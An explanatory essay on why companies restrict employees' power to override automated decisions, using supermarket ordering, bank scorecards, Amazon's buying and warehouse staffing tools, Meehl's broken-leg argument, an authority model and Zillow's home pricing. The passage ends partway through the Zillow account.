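# Why companies remove human override of automated decisions, and whether people override too often

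## What an override is and how companies restrict it

An override occurs when a person replaces an automated system's recommendation or decision with a different one. Many companies use software to propose how much stock to order, which loan applicants to accept, whom to interview for a job or where in a warehouse to send a worker. Discretion is the power a company gives an employee to overrule the software. Some companies have started to take that power away, arguing that employees use it too often and make results worse. Others keep it or limit how often employees can use it.

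### From recommendation to outcome

Supermarket ordering is a convenient example because the whole process takes only a few days. Özdemir and Tenhiälä's *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* studies an upmarket European chain where a system proposes each store's orders. The system forecasts demand from past sales, accounts for the stock on hand, and weighs the cost of running out against the cost of carrying too much. In each store, one designated employee per product group confirms or changes the proposals. The delivery arrives two to four days later, and the store then finds out whether the stock lasts until the next possible delivery.

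Suppose the system proposes twelve packs of a ready-made meal and the employee orders eight. She may have gathered from talking to customers that they are tiring of the product. That would be private information, meaning something the employee knows about the case that is missing from the system. If she is right about the customers, her override prevents four packs from being wasted. Or she may remember that the store sold only eight packs last week but forget that it had none left for the last two days. Forecasting methods for this situation estimate demand from the rate of sale before the stock ran out, so a sound proposal can look too high to someone who assumes that customers wanted only eight. In that case the store will probably run out again, and her order is a wrongful override, one that replaces a better decision with a worse one. The company's records are the same either way, a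 proposal of twelve and an order of eight.

Nobody sees what would have happened with twelve packs. Every judgement about overrides therefore relies partly on inference about this missing counterfactual, the outcome of the decision not taken.

Banks have the most developed vocabulary for overrides. Two manuals for US bank examiners set it out: the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (chapters dated March 2007) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's (OCC) *Credit Card Lending* (2021). The algorithms they cover are mostly scorecards, statistical models that give an applicant points for factors such as past repayment and current debt, and compare the total with a cut-off. Approving an applicant who scores below the cut-off is a low-side override, and refusing one who scores above it is a high-side override.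 The FDIC also classifies overrides by their grounds. An informational override rests on a fact that the score leaves out, and an intuitional override rests on judgement alone. A policy override follows a special rule set by management for some type of application, so a bank can have many overrides even if its staff use little discretion.

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that people change, and it depends heavily on which decisions are counted. In the main supermarket data, employees cut 1,780 orders below the system's proposal. That is 8.6 percent of all 20,787 daily ordering decisions, but on many of those days the system proposed no order, so there was nothing to cut. Employees cut about 16 percent of the roughly 11,300 orders the system did propose, and the share rises to 21 percent if the orders they increased are included.

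### Degrees of discretion

In the loosest arrangement, the system only advises, and the employee may ignore its recommendation without explanation. According to the OCC, small banks with few applications tend to work this way, with the score as one of many inputs to an underwriter's own judgement. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) studied supermarket managers who could also modify the order advice they received, and who consistently did so.

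A company can restrict overrides slightly by requiring employees to record a reason, often chosen from a list of codes. The employee still makes the final decision. The OCC reports that banks typically track how overridden loans perform by reason, approving analyst and score band. Entering a code takes the employee a few seconds, and it lets the bank see later which kinds of reason were given for loans that customers repaid.

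The next restriction is to require a superior's approval for an override. Some banks already use scores to route applications between junior and senior underwriters. If a bank routes overrides the same way, a junior underwriter who wants to lend to someone below the cut-off has to persuade a senior colleague first.

A cap limits how many overrides an employee may make, or how large they may be. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested a cap at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines, where an AI system plans the restocking. They assigned 553 workers to one of three regimes: no overrides, free overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine, meaning decisions to stock less of a product than the system proposes. A worker under the cap who doubts five of the proposed quantities has to choose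 which two to reduce. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) treats such an allowance as a budget that people spend over time, so whether to use an override now depends on how many remain and how long they must last. Özdemir and Tenhiälä simulated a cap on size, which blocks any reduction larger than eight units, the average in their data, and allows the rest.

Under hard enforcement, the strictest setting, the software carries out its decision and the employee cannot change it. The vending workers without override rights worked under it, and Amazon has made it a 2026 goal for its warehouse staffing software, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), a newsletter's summary of reporting by Business Insider. Hard enforcement rules out changes to individual decisions, but a manager can still set objectives and review performance in the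 aggregate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this role a human over the loop and distinguishes it from a human in the loop, who approves each decision, and a human on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions.

One company may use several of these arrangements at once. According to the OCC, most large retail lenders let the system automatically approve applications with high scores and reject those with low scores, and send only borderline applications to an underwriter. Few companies allow discretion in all decisions or in none, so it is usually more useful to ask which decisions allow it.

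Practice can also differ from the formal rule. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Client advisers had the authority to change the category. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy regulator for its own institutions, reports in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) that advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers in those offices worked under something close to hard enforcement, even though they formally had discretion.

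### Override and appeal

An employee's override differs from an affected person's right to appeal. The employee acts for the company, usually before the decision takes effect, and the customer or applicant may never hear of it. The affected person starts an appeal, and to do so must know that a decision was made and why. The EDPS therefore holds that organisations must explain an automated decision well enough for that person to understand, review and challenge it.

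Employee overrides and appeals can exist separately. A bank could bar its underwriters from changing automatic rejections and still let rejected applicants ask for a human review. A supermarket can let its staff change every automated order, even though nobody would have a reason to appeal one. An argument for removing the employee's override therefore does not by itself justify removing the appeal. But if an appeal is to have any effect, a company that has removed the override must still give somebody the power to reverse a decision.

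### The two errors

Deciding how much discretion to give employees means weighing two errors. An employee may let a system's mistake stand, or may wrongfully override a system that is right. One cause of uncorrected mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. One cause of wrongful overrides is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

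According to Zhao and colleagues, the vending company faces a dilemma because full override rights let in human bias and noise, while a ban may shut out valuable private information. A restriction that reduces wrongful overrides will generally leave more of the system's mistakes in place, unless it stops bad overrides more than good ones. Hard enforcement eliminates wrongful overrides but guarantees that every mistake by the system goes through. Full discretion, however, does not guarantee that those mistakes are corrected, because employees can fail to notice them.

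The errors also differ in cost. In the supermarket data, the profit on a unit averaged 4.14 times the estimated cost of holding one in stock, so losing a sale because of an unwise cut cost far more than keeping a surplus pack that nobody cut. Özdemir and Tenhiälä note that running out of spare parts or medical supplies can be more serious still. A company that counts errors without weighing their cost may allow too much or too little discretion.

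### What a high override rate can and cannot show

A high override rate does not prove that either the system or the staff are performing badly. In a second set of data from the supermarket chain, covering two other stores, employees cut 842 of 3,901 proposals, or 22 percent. The product then ran out in 154 of those cases. In the other 688, it lasted until the next delivery and the cut saved some stock. The 22 percent rate does not distinguish between these outcomes. Even the separate counts do not show whether the cuts were worthwhile overall, because some of the 154 shortages would have occurred anyway, only later, and because one lost sale outweighs several units of saved stock.

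The same override rate can have different causes. The OCC treats overrides as a sign that the model may lack important information, in which case employees are making up for the gap. It also warns that excessive overrides can make a scoring model less effective and may indicate illegal discrimination by the lender. Van Donselaar and colleagues observe that store managers may depart from automated order advice because they think the system is poor, but also because their own incentives differ from its goal of minimising cost. The FDIC accepts that override rates may rise when a bank moves to a new approach, until the bank has gained reasonable confidence in it.

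A very high or very low override rate is a good reason to investigate. The FDIC considers a high volume of overrides equivalent to having no cut-off, and says that it jeopardises the bank's ability to measure whether its scoring works. But a high rate doesn't show whether the underwriters' decisions were better than those the cut-off would have produced. The FDIC also lists extremely low or non-existent exceptions to lending policy as a warning sign, alongside high ones, because a policy that nobody breaks may be too general to set limits. Where managers forbid overrides, as in some Polish job centres, a low rate mostly reflects the prohibition.

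Strictly speaking, the claim that employees override "too often" is about the marginal override, which is the least justified one they still make. That override can do harm even if overrides help on average.

### Remove, keep or limit

Some people want to remove the override because they think employees' changes do more harm than good, so the system should carry out its own decisions. Others want to keep it because they think employees have private information and catch mistakes that would otherwise go through. A third group wants to limit it because they think a well-chosen restriction makes people give up mostly bad overrides and keep the good ones.

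Much of the disagreement is about whether overrides help on average. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77 percent when they overrode a data-driven tool. Taken alone, that figure favours removing overrides, but the merchants raised profitability for products in their growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A company that can tell good overrides from bad ones before the results are in therefore has a reason to restrict only the bad ones. Otherwise, it has to allow all overrides or none.

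People also disagree about what a company loses when it removes the override. It loses information that only its employees have about individual cases. It may also lose a way to improve the system, since banks use the record of overrides to adjust their models and cut-offs, and hard enforcement ends that record. Finally, the law may decide whether a company can remove the override. An order for ready-made meals raises few legal questions, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides for human intervention in some decisions about people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that this safeguard is real only if the person who intervenes has the authority to override and suffers no career penalty for using it.

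## The case for removing the override

Amazon is the best-documented example of a company that let employees overrule its software and later concluded that they should stop. It reached that conclusion in the 2010s about the staff who bought its inventory. In 2026 its planners wanted to do much the same with the managers who assign workers in its warehouses. Most of the evidence comes from former employees and leaked documents, and Amazon disputes part of it.

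### Hands off the wheel

Amazon used to rely on vendor managers, each responsible for a group of brands. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, gives the example of a vendor manager for a detergent, who worked out how much of it each warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price and placed the orders. In 2012 senior leaders began to ask whether people had to do this. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that year as director of machine learning, led the scientists who tried to forecast demand by algorithm. Textbook methods worked for perhaps a thousand products that sold in volume but failed on those that sold only occasionally, and Amazon had 20 million products. The team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the result with what the human staff had achieved.

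When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon added them to the vendor managers' ordering tools as advice. In 2015 it named the project Hands off the Wheel, and senior leaders set high targets for the share of retail decisions made without employee involvement.

Amazon then reduced its employees' discretion in stages. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), staff could at first override the software easily. If a brand told Amazon about a coming advertising campaign, for example, a manager could raise the order to meet demand that the algorithm had not forecast. Later, anyone who changed an order had to justify the change, and the general push to automate made people reluctant to try. Some changes also needed approval from a category manager, a much more senior executive. For short promotions called lightning deals, Amazon removed employees from the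 decision altogether. Manufacturers logged into a portal that determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many units it would buy.

Amazon has confirmed the programme but describes its purpose differently. Amazon (2020) used the programme's name on its website and said the aim was to free people to build new products, without eliminating jobs. Amazon Science's *reMARS revisited* describes a talk, "Hands-off-the-wheel automation", by two of Amazon's supply-chain executives.

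Some of the people who lost the power to override thought Amazon was right. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model". Former staff also told Bloomberg that Amazon discouraged overrides as the software proved precise. But neither Bloomberg nor TheWrap gives figures on how the overridden orders turned out, so it is hard to separate what Amazon gained by stopping overrides from what it gained by having good forecasts.

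### Staffing the warehouse

Amazon's warehouse managers once used spreadsheets and instinct to decide how many people to put at each station. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that, starting around 2014, the company brought its spreadsheet experts to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. In the spring of 2019, executives told the managers of BFI4, a large warehouse near Seattle, to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which the program updated every 15 minutes. The managers could still override the program if they saw something go wrong, but they were mostly under orders to leave it alone.

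A newer tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, works on a much shorter cycle, rechecking staffing about every three minutes and flagging workers who should move from an overstaffed area to a busier one. The pilot focused on loading packages into outbound carts, and Amazon aimed to bring the tool to all its robotics-equipped fulfilment centres in North America within the year. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) summarises internal documents about the tool that Business Insider obtained in 2026.

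According to projections in the documents, it could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon said these numbers were inaccurate and came from hypothetical models with no basis in real productivity. The savings work out to about $28 an hour, so the dollar figure may be little more than the hours multiplied by the cost of labour. If so, it would leave out the cost of any packages that went out late because the software left an area short-staffed.

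*亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's detailed account of Business Insider's reporting, also describes the related tools DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station, which automatically records when workers in support roles sign in. According to the documents, using such systems fully would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

In internal Slack messages from earlier in 2026, some Amazon managers asked engineers to switch off the automatic staffing controls or to let the head of each site do so. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked the company to turn it off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager replied within minutes that enforcement was off for the time being. So there was still an override during the test, but a manager had to ask someone else to use it.

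Amazon's planners believed that manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model unless the system imposed limits. They planned to track managers' changes more closely, then restrict how far a manager could depart from a recommendation, and finally enforce the software's decisions. According to a planning document quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." One of the planners' measures of success for the year was a fall in manual staffing interventions, which hard enforcement would produce whether or not packages moved any faster.

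Amazon says the story's premise is wrong. The company describes a pilot at a few US sites, where managers still make the final staffing decisions and the software gives them better information. Its spokesperson says the quotations came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. The Slack channel had only a few managers in it and existed to collect criticism of the pilot. The wider rollout could still change.

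Much of this is compatible with the documents. Managers can have the last word in a pilot while planners intend to take it away later, so the disagreement is over whether Amazon still plans to do that. The idea has spread beyond buying. *Automating Amazon ATS Labor Planning with Serverless AWS*, a profile of the Amazon engineer Kamnani, says a separate tool for planning labour at more than 100 sorting centres is moving the organisation toward fully autonomous, "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

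### Losing the gain the company paid for

The planners' main argument is that overrides destroy the benefit the company bought the system for. Software that only recommends moves saves nothing until someone carries them out. If managers reject many of its recommendations, the company has paid for the software but still runs the warehouse largely as before.

Suppose that the 7 million hours come evenly from all the recommendations, and that a manager who overrides one does what he would have done without the software. An override rate of 25 percent would then reduce the saving to 5.25 million hours. The loss could be larger, because every transfer involves two areas. If sorting has four people too many and loading has four too few, a sorting manager who refuses to release anyone leaves loading short. The loading manager will then fall behind even if he follows every recommendation.

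This argument assumes that managers won't follow the recommendations unless the company forces them to, and that the recommendations they reject are better than what they do instead. The pilot gives some support to the first assumption. The projected savings can't establish the second, because they come from a model built on the assumption that its plan is right, so every departure from the plan counts as a loss.

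The case for removing the override depends on how well managers choose which decisions to override, so showing that the software is better than managers on average would not be enough either. Suppose the software makes the better choice in 90 cases out of 100. If managers override only the other ten, every override improves the result. If they override ten cases at random, about nine of their changes will do harm. Kesavan and Kushwaha's car-parts experiment and research on managers who overrule hiring tests are therefore more relevant here than any general comparison of people with algorithms, though neither concerns warehouse staffing.

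Amazon's managers say many of the rejected recommendations were bad. Some complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in package volume and proposed cuts that made no sense on the floor. Others said it took people away from areas with urgent work. One reported that its staffing changes left packages circulating around the building instead of being processed the first time, and wanted the software turned off until engineers fixed it.

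Their complaint about overreaction is plausible, partly because AutoFlow had the same fault in 2019, when it sent workers to new stations after modest shifts in demand and then sent them back a couple of hours later. A shorter cycle can make this worse. If packages arrive independently at an average of 100 a minute, the number arriving in a given period typically varies by about the square root of its average. That is about 39 of the 1,500 packages expected in 15 minutes, or 2.6 percent, but 17 of the 300 expected in three minutes, or nearly 6 percent. Software that reacts to each three-minute count will therefore react to apparent surges and lulls that are only chance.

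Engineers can reduce the problem by averaging over a longer period or having the software ignore small imbalances. AutoFlow improved, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, and Amazon says it is still refining the newer tools. Refining the tools is a reasonable answer to the managers' complaint, but it also suggests that the company should fix such faults before it stops managers from correcting them.

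### Managers protecting their own area

Even a manager with good judgment may pursue the wrong goal for the company. Spare workers protect an area's manager against a sudden surge, but the whole site pays for them. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers especially distrusted recommendations that seemed likely to leave their own area understaffed. Some of the Slack messages came from managers who wanted to keep more workers in their area to maintain its productivity.

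The company has good reason to want those spare workers in a shared pool. Suppose a site has four areas and each keeps four extra people in case of a surge, 16 in total. If the surges are independent and similar in size, they will rarely all come at once. The reserve needed grows with the square root of the number of areas, so a shared pool of about eight would give roughly the same protection. Even a sensible manager can't achieve this alone. A manager who gives up three workers takes a risk for the benefit of the others and can't be sure that they will do the same.

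Consistent with this account, Amazon acknowledges in its documents that some warehouses carried too many staff, "hid" hours by manually altering time records, or used loopholes to get around the system's rules. An employee who was only acting on better information would have less need to hide what she was doing.

However, some managers kept extra people because they thought the work required more than the software recommended. In the records, this looks the same as hoarding, because either way the override adds staff to the manager's own area. To tell the two apart, the company would have to find out whether the extra workers were busy and whether another area fell behind for lack of them.

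The saving from a shared pool also depends on conditions that managers dispute. Workers must be able to do each other's jobs and move between areas quickly. The areas must also surge at different times, but a holiday rush can reach all four on the same day. The site then needs all 16 extra workers, and a pool of eight is too small.

A company that accepts the whole argument can take the decision away from the area managers, but it could instead judge them on the output of the whole site or charge each area for the workers it holds. Changing what managers are judged on would let them keep acting on what they know, though it might work slowly and would give the company less control from minute to minute.

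### Uniform treatment

Two managers with the same workload may staff it differently because one is cautious and the other is eager to release people. Amazon says its tools are meant to help managers make more consistent staffing decisions. In lending, consistency also matters because examiners worry that overrides may conceal illegal discrimination.

The argument for uniformity rests partly on the value judgement that a company should treat similar cases alike. It also depends on the empirical premise that the software can tell which cases are similar. One Amazon manager doubted this and asked on Slack whether the software took into account that Henry, who was six foot three and weighed 250 pounds, was far better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who was 67, weighed less than 100 pounds and was under five feet tall. Software that counted each of them as one worker would treat swapping them as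 no change.

This example also shows why a company might distrust such judgements. A manager who assigns work by age and body size may know something useful, or may be stereotyping someone who does the job well. If the difference is real, it should show up in how much each person gets done, and the company could add that data to the software. Until it does, hard enforcement would make treatment more uniform but staffing worse.

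Uniform software also repeats the same mistake everywhere. Herbrich recalls in TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers* that Amazon's forecasting system once failed to produce predictions for some basic fashion products, including white socks. A review found that the company's data contained 58,000 colour categories because of misspellings and non-standard spellings. When staff standardised the colours, the forecasts returned to normal. A team of human buyers would never have all made that mistake at once, but they also could not have corrected it everywhere with one repair.

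According to Herbrich, vendor managers used to decide how many units to buy, and now they look for errors in the information the algorithm uses. A company can keep some human influence this way after it removes the override. For example, a manager who hears about an advertising campaign would enter it as an expected rise in demand and let the software set the order. But this only works if the software accepts that kind of information and can use it before the decision is due.

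### Speed and labour cost

A recommendation that changes every three minutes changes 200 times in a ten-hour shift. If a manager spent 30 seconds checking each version, that would take an hour and 40 minutes, and some of the recommendations would be out of date before anyone acted on them. US warehouse managers also supervise more people than they used to, with about ten workers each in 2012 and almost twice as many by 2020, according to government figures cited by Bloomberg Businessweek.

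Amazon's retail business faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. Amazon Science reports that by 2011, when annual revenue had reached nearly $48 billion, senior leaders already believed that the company's size would require automated buying. Herbrich told Kantrowitz that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles 10,000 to 100,000, although Amazon says he was only giving an example. A catalogue of 20 million products would need 40,000 vendor managers if each handled 500, but 2,000 if each handled 10,000. A former employee said that the staff in some categories had fallen from 12 people to three within two years.

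Amazon also had a cheaper model in its own marketplace, where outside sellers set their prices and list products without dealing with an employee. People familiar with the business told Bloomberg that one marketplace employee would achieve faster growth than a 15-person retail team in the same category. The marketplace's operating margin was reportedly 10 percent, against 5 percent for retail. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing people, because marketplace sellers also carry the risk of unsold stock, which Amazon bears when it buys products itself.

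Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT's business school, extends the argument to companies in general. In an extract from a 2026 book, published as MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Cheek writes that office workers who use AI well can move quickly, while equally diligent people are held up by a hierarchy of approvals designed for the last century. Cheek predicts that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions a machine could already have made.

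Cheek applies this argument only to decisions that may not need a person. Few people would object to removing an approval that adds nothing, but it is hard to identify which approvals those are. A company has to know that the machine's choice is at least as good as a person's, and that acting sooner is worth more than catching the errors a reviewer would have found. Both are empirical questions, and the answers can differ between two decisions in the same building. For example, it is easy to move a worker back from another area after ten minutes, but hard to undo the purchase of a season's supply of winter coats.

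A human in the loop creates a bottleneck because nothing happens until that person approves. With a manager on the loop instead, the software can act at once and the manager can step in when something looks wrong. Speed is therefore a strong reason to end routine approvals but a much weaker reason to remove the override. Labour cost strengthens the case for removal somewhat, since a company that keeps the override has to pay somebody to watch. Amazon partly addressed this cost for AutoFlow by moving the troubleshooting to an office in Arizona, where employees can monitor several warehouses at once.

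Amazon's managers complained that enforcing the software's decisions could slow work down. They said the software sometimes prevented them from reassigning idle workers, and that workers could not accept new tasks while different systems synchronised. A manager standing nearby could have given those workers something to do within seconds.

### Measuring the algorithm

According to Amazon's documents, the company also needs enforcement to properly measure the algorithm's accuracy. If the software recommends 20 people for an area and the manager keeps 24, the company never sees whether 20 would have been enough.

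Demand forecasts are easier to check than staffing plans. Herbrich's team could test its formulas against the previous year's purchases because most of what customers bought did not depend on the forecast. A staffing plan changes the result it is meant to predict, so old records are much less useful for judging how it would have worked.

Overrides can also damage the data that the software learns from, especially when managers conceal them. Suppose ten people load 1,000 packages in an hour, but the manager's records show only eight people. The true rate is 100 packages per person, but the recorded rate is 125. If the software uses the recorded rate, it will recommend eight people the next time it expects 1,000 packages. The manager will find that eight aren't enough, add two more and again leave them out of the records. The recommendation will have been too low partly because of his earlier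 overrides, as Amazon argues.

That problem calls for accurate records, which a company can require without taking away the power to override. Automatic sign-in, such as Right Link Station provides, would help. It is harder to deal with the fact that when a manager overrides a recommendation, the company can't see what would have happened if the manager had followed it. This gives the company a reason to enforce some recommendations, but it can do so on randomly selected shifts for a limited time. If it enforced every recommendation permanently, it could no longer see what managers would have achieved by overriding.

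Amazon's experience at BFI4 shows both the appeal and the drawbacks of such a trial. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department there in 2019, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the early message was to "let the train run into the wall" so the software's developers could learn from it. He believed his team would have done better than the software, and he found the instruction hard to accept. In effect, the company accepted worse staffing for a while in the hope of better recommendations later. The software did improve, while managers could still step in when something went badly wrong.

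If Amazon's planners are right that they can't measure the algorithm's accuracy while managers keep changing its decisions, they have a good reason to run a trial. But in that case they can't yet know that those changes make staffing worse, which is the main reason they give for making enforcement permanent.

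## The case for keeping the override

An employee sometimes knows one fact that the software lacks and that settles the case. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula based on things like a man's age and temperament predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. She should ignore the formula and expect him to stay at home.

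### The broken leg

The formula fails here even if its builders did everything right, because broken legs are rare. If two people in a thousand have a broken leg, a sample of 500 will contain about one of them, which is too few to show how much a broken leg should count. The observer doesn't need a sample, because she knows from general experience how a broken leg affects a person's plans, and she can see whether someone has one.

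An employee who knows that roadworks will close the street outside her supermarket tomorrow is in much the same position, as is a warehouse manager who can see that a conveyor has stopped. An employee who senses that customers are tiring of a ready-made meal may also be right, but Meehl's example supports her less, because she can't be sure that they are tiring of it or how that would affect sales.

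Some psychologists of the time went further than Meehl. Gordon Allport held that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because every person is different. On that view, any case might be an exception, and no record of past accuracy could justify taking the decision away from a person. Meehl's example supports departing from the formula in a much narrower set of cases, those where someone can point to a fact that plainly changes the odds.

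Meehl also thought that people see broken legs too often. With the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he later warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find so many exceptions that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Suppose that 100 predictions include one real broken leg, and that the formula is right in four out of five of the other cases. An observer spots the broken leg but also mistakes five ordinary cases for exceptions. When she reverses the formula in those five, she typically loses four correct predictions and gains one. Her six overrides therefore correct two errors and create four, so she would have done better to make none, even though she was right about the broken leg.

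The company's reply to the broken-leg argument rests on a large body of research. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, collected 136 studies that compared human judgement with a mechanical method, from a simple cut-off to a regression equation. The predictions concerned health and human behaviour, including diagnoses, parole violations and success in training. The mechanical method was clearly better in 64 studies, about equal in 64 and clearly worse in eight, where "clearly" meant a gap such as 60 percent correct against 50 percent. In most of the studies, the people had all the information that went into the formula and more, so they could have noticed a broken leg. The eight studies that favoured people had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them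 to chance and the people's extra information.

These results are strong evidence against replacing the formula with a person, but weaker evidence against letting a person override it occasionally. Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to make a prediction while the formula had to cover everybody, because the clinicians could have skipped the hard cases. They were right to do so for a fair comparison, but an employee with discretion does what those clinicians did. She leaves most of the software's decisions alone and steps in where she feels sure, so the value of her overrides depends on how well she picks the cases. Meehl's test of this was to ask how often a clinician who said a patient was different had been right when saying so before.

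### Knowledge outside the data

Much of what employees know never reaches a database. Konjen (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* that software overlooks mentoring, informal leadership and creative work when it evaluates staff, because they are hard to measure. The paper is conceptual and includes no measurements. For example, a packer who spends an hour teaching a newcomer packs fewer parcels in that hour. Software that counts parcels might move her somewhere busier, while a manager who can see her teaching would leave her where she is.

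A company can answer that more information does not always improve decisions. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin in which counsellors predicted the grades of first-year college students. The counsellors had each student's aptitude score, school record, several other test results, an eight-page personal form and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and school record predicted the women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and the men's grades better.

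Sarbin's counsellors had a lot of general information about every student, and probably gave weight to things that mattered little because of it. A manager who knows that the conveyor has stopped has a single fact with an obvious consequence. Local knowledge is therefore a strong reason to keep the override when an employee knows a fact of that kind, but a rather weak one when the employee has only an overall feel for the case, even if it comes from years of experience.

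### Authority and initiative

Employees have to gather the knowledge that the argument so far has taken as given, and they may stop if nobody lets them act on what they find. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They had bosses and subordinates in mind, but the boss in their model can just as well stand for a company that relies on software.

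In the model, a company and an employee have to choose one project from several that look alike at first. The company's favourite would earn it a profit of B. The employee's favourite would give him a private benefit of b, such as easier work or a better career. Their interests partly overlap, so the company can expect a fraction α of B from the employee's favourite, and the employee can expect a fraction β of b from the company's. Each side can make an effort to learn what the projects are worth. The company succeeds with probability E and the employee with probability e, and a side that fails learns nothing.

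Suppose the company has the final say. When it is informed, it picks its own favourite. When it is uninformed and the employee is informed, it accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. Leaving aside the cost of its own effort, the company can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Now suppose the employee has the final say. When he is informed he picks his favourite, and otherwise he takes the company's suggestion, if it has one. The company can expect

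eαB + (1 − e)EB.

If e and E were the same in both arrangements, the company would always do at least as well by keeping the final say. The difference is eE(1 − α)B, which comes entirely from cases where both sides are informed and want different things. Aghion and Tirole call this difference the loss of control.

However, e depends on who has the final say. When the company has it, the employee's knowledge matters only if the company is uninformed, so becoming informed is worth (1 − E)b to him. When the employee has it, becoming informed is worth (1 − βE)b, because he gets his favourite project instead of whatever the company would have suggested. The second amount is larger unless the two sides agree completely, so he makes more effort to become informed when he has the final say.

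An invented example shows how the two effects can balance. Suppose E is 0.5, α is 0.8 and β is 0.5, and the employee chooses a level of effort that makes e equal to the value of being informed, as a share of b. With the company in charge, e is 0.5 and the company expects 0.70B. If it handed over the decision and e stayed at 0.5, it would expect only 0.65B. But handing over the decision raises e to 0.75, so the company expects 0.725B, slightly more than if it had kept control.

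Hard enforcement is stricter than company control in this model, where an uninformed company still listens to its employee. If the software always carries out its own choice, the employee gains nothing by being informed, and e falls to zero. The company is left with 0.5B, even if we generously assume that software with no useful information does no harm. This is the strongest form of the argument from initiative, and it explains why a company could find, after some years of enforcement, that staff who once had plenty of private information now have little.

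The same model also supports the company's case when the company is well informed. If E is 0.9, the company expects about 0.91B when it has the final say and about 0.85B when the employee does. Hard enforcement gives it 0.90B, still more than it gets when the employee has the final say. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a company should keep authority over decisions on which it is very well informed, since the employee's initiative then adds little. Good software may put a company in that position for ordinary orders, though perhaps not for a newly launched product.

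They also expect companies to keep authority over decisions that affect other divisions, because α is low when a manager's favourite choice hurts his colleagues. A warehouse manager who holds on to spare workers is a good example. In the model, the employee is searching for a good option. If everyone already knows which action is wrong, as with a manager who falsifies time records, closer supervision simply makes people behave better.

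Aghion and Tirole offer examples from large firms in support of their predictions but say that conclusive evidence would take more thorough studies. Their result is therefore a reason to look for a fall in initiative after a company removes the override, but a company can't use it to estimate how large the fall will be.

### Zillow's pricing analysts

The property website Zillow nearly removed staff from its pricing decisions, and large losses followed. From 2018 to 2021, its Zillow Offers business bought houses for cash, made minor repairs and resold them. The price depended on the Zestimate, Zillow's valuation model, which by 2021 used a neural network to estimate a house's value from its features, location and local market.

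At first, people had a real say in Zillow's pricing. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), an order by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in a lawsuit by Zillow's investors, gives the investors' account of the process. A pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate and recommended a figure, and further models then estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. *What Went Wrong With Zillow*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Parker and Putzier (2021), reports that more than 100 analysts checked the algorithm's numbers against comparable sales. These checks lowered the risk of overpaying but made it harder to buy and sell many houses quickly and cheaply.

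In February 2021 Zillow began basing initial offers in some markets on the Zestimate, without a pricing expert. That spring it found that it had made more than twice the expected profit on its sales, because the algorithm had underestimated how fast prices were rising. It was also far behind its purchase target and its main competitor, Opendoor. Executives responded with Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up by offering more.

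Parker and Putzier report that Zillow then set its system to automatically raise the prices analysts suggested. One of these increases, the "gross pricing overlay", could add up to 7 percent. Analysts whose job was to confirm prices found that the system routinely overrode their decisions. Some complained in meetings and on Slack, but managers mostly didn't respond or said the model was working as intended.

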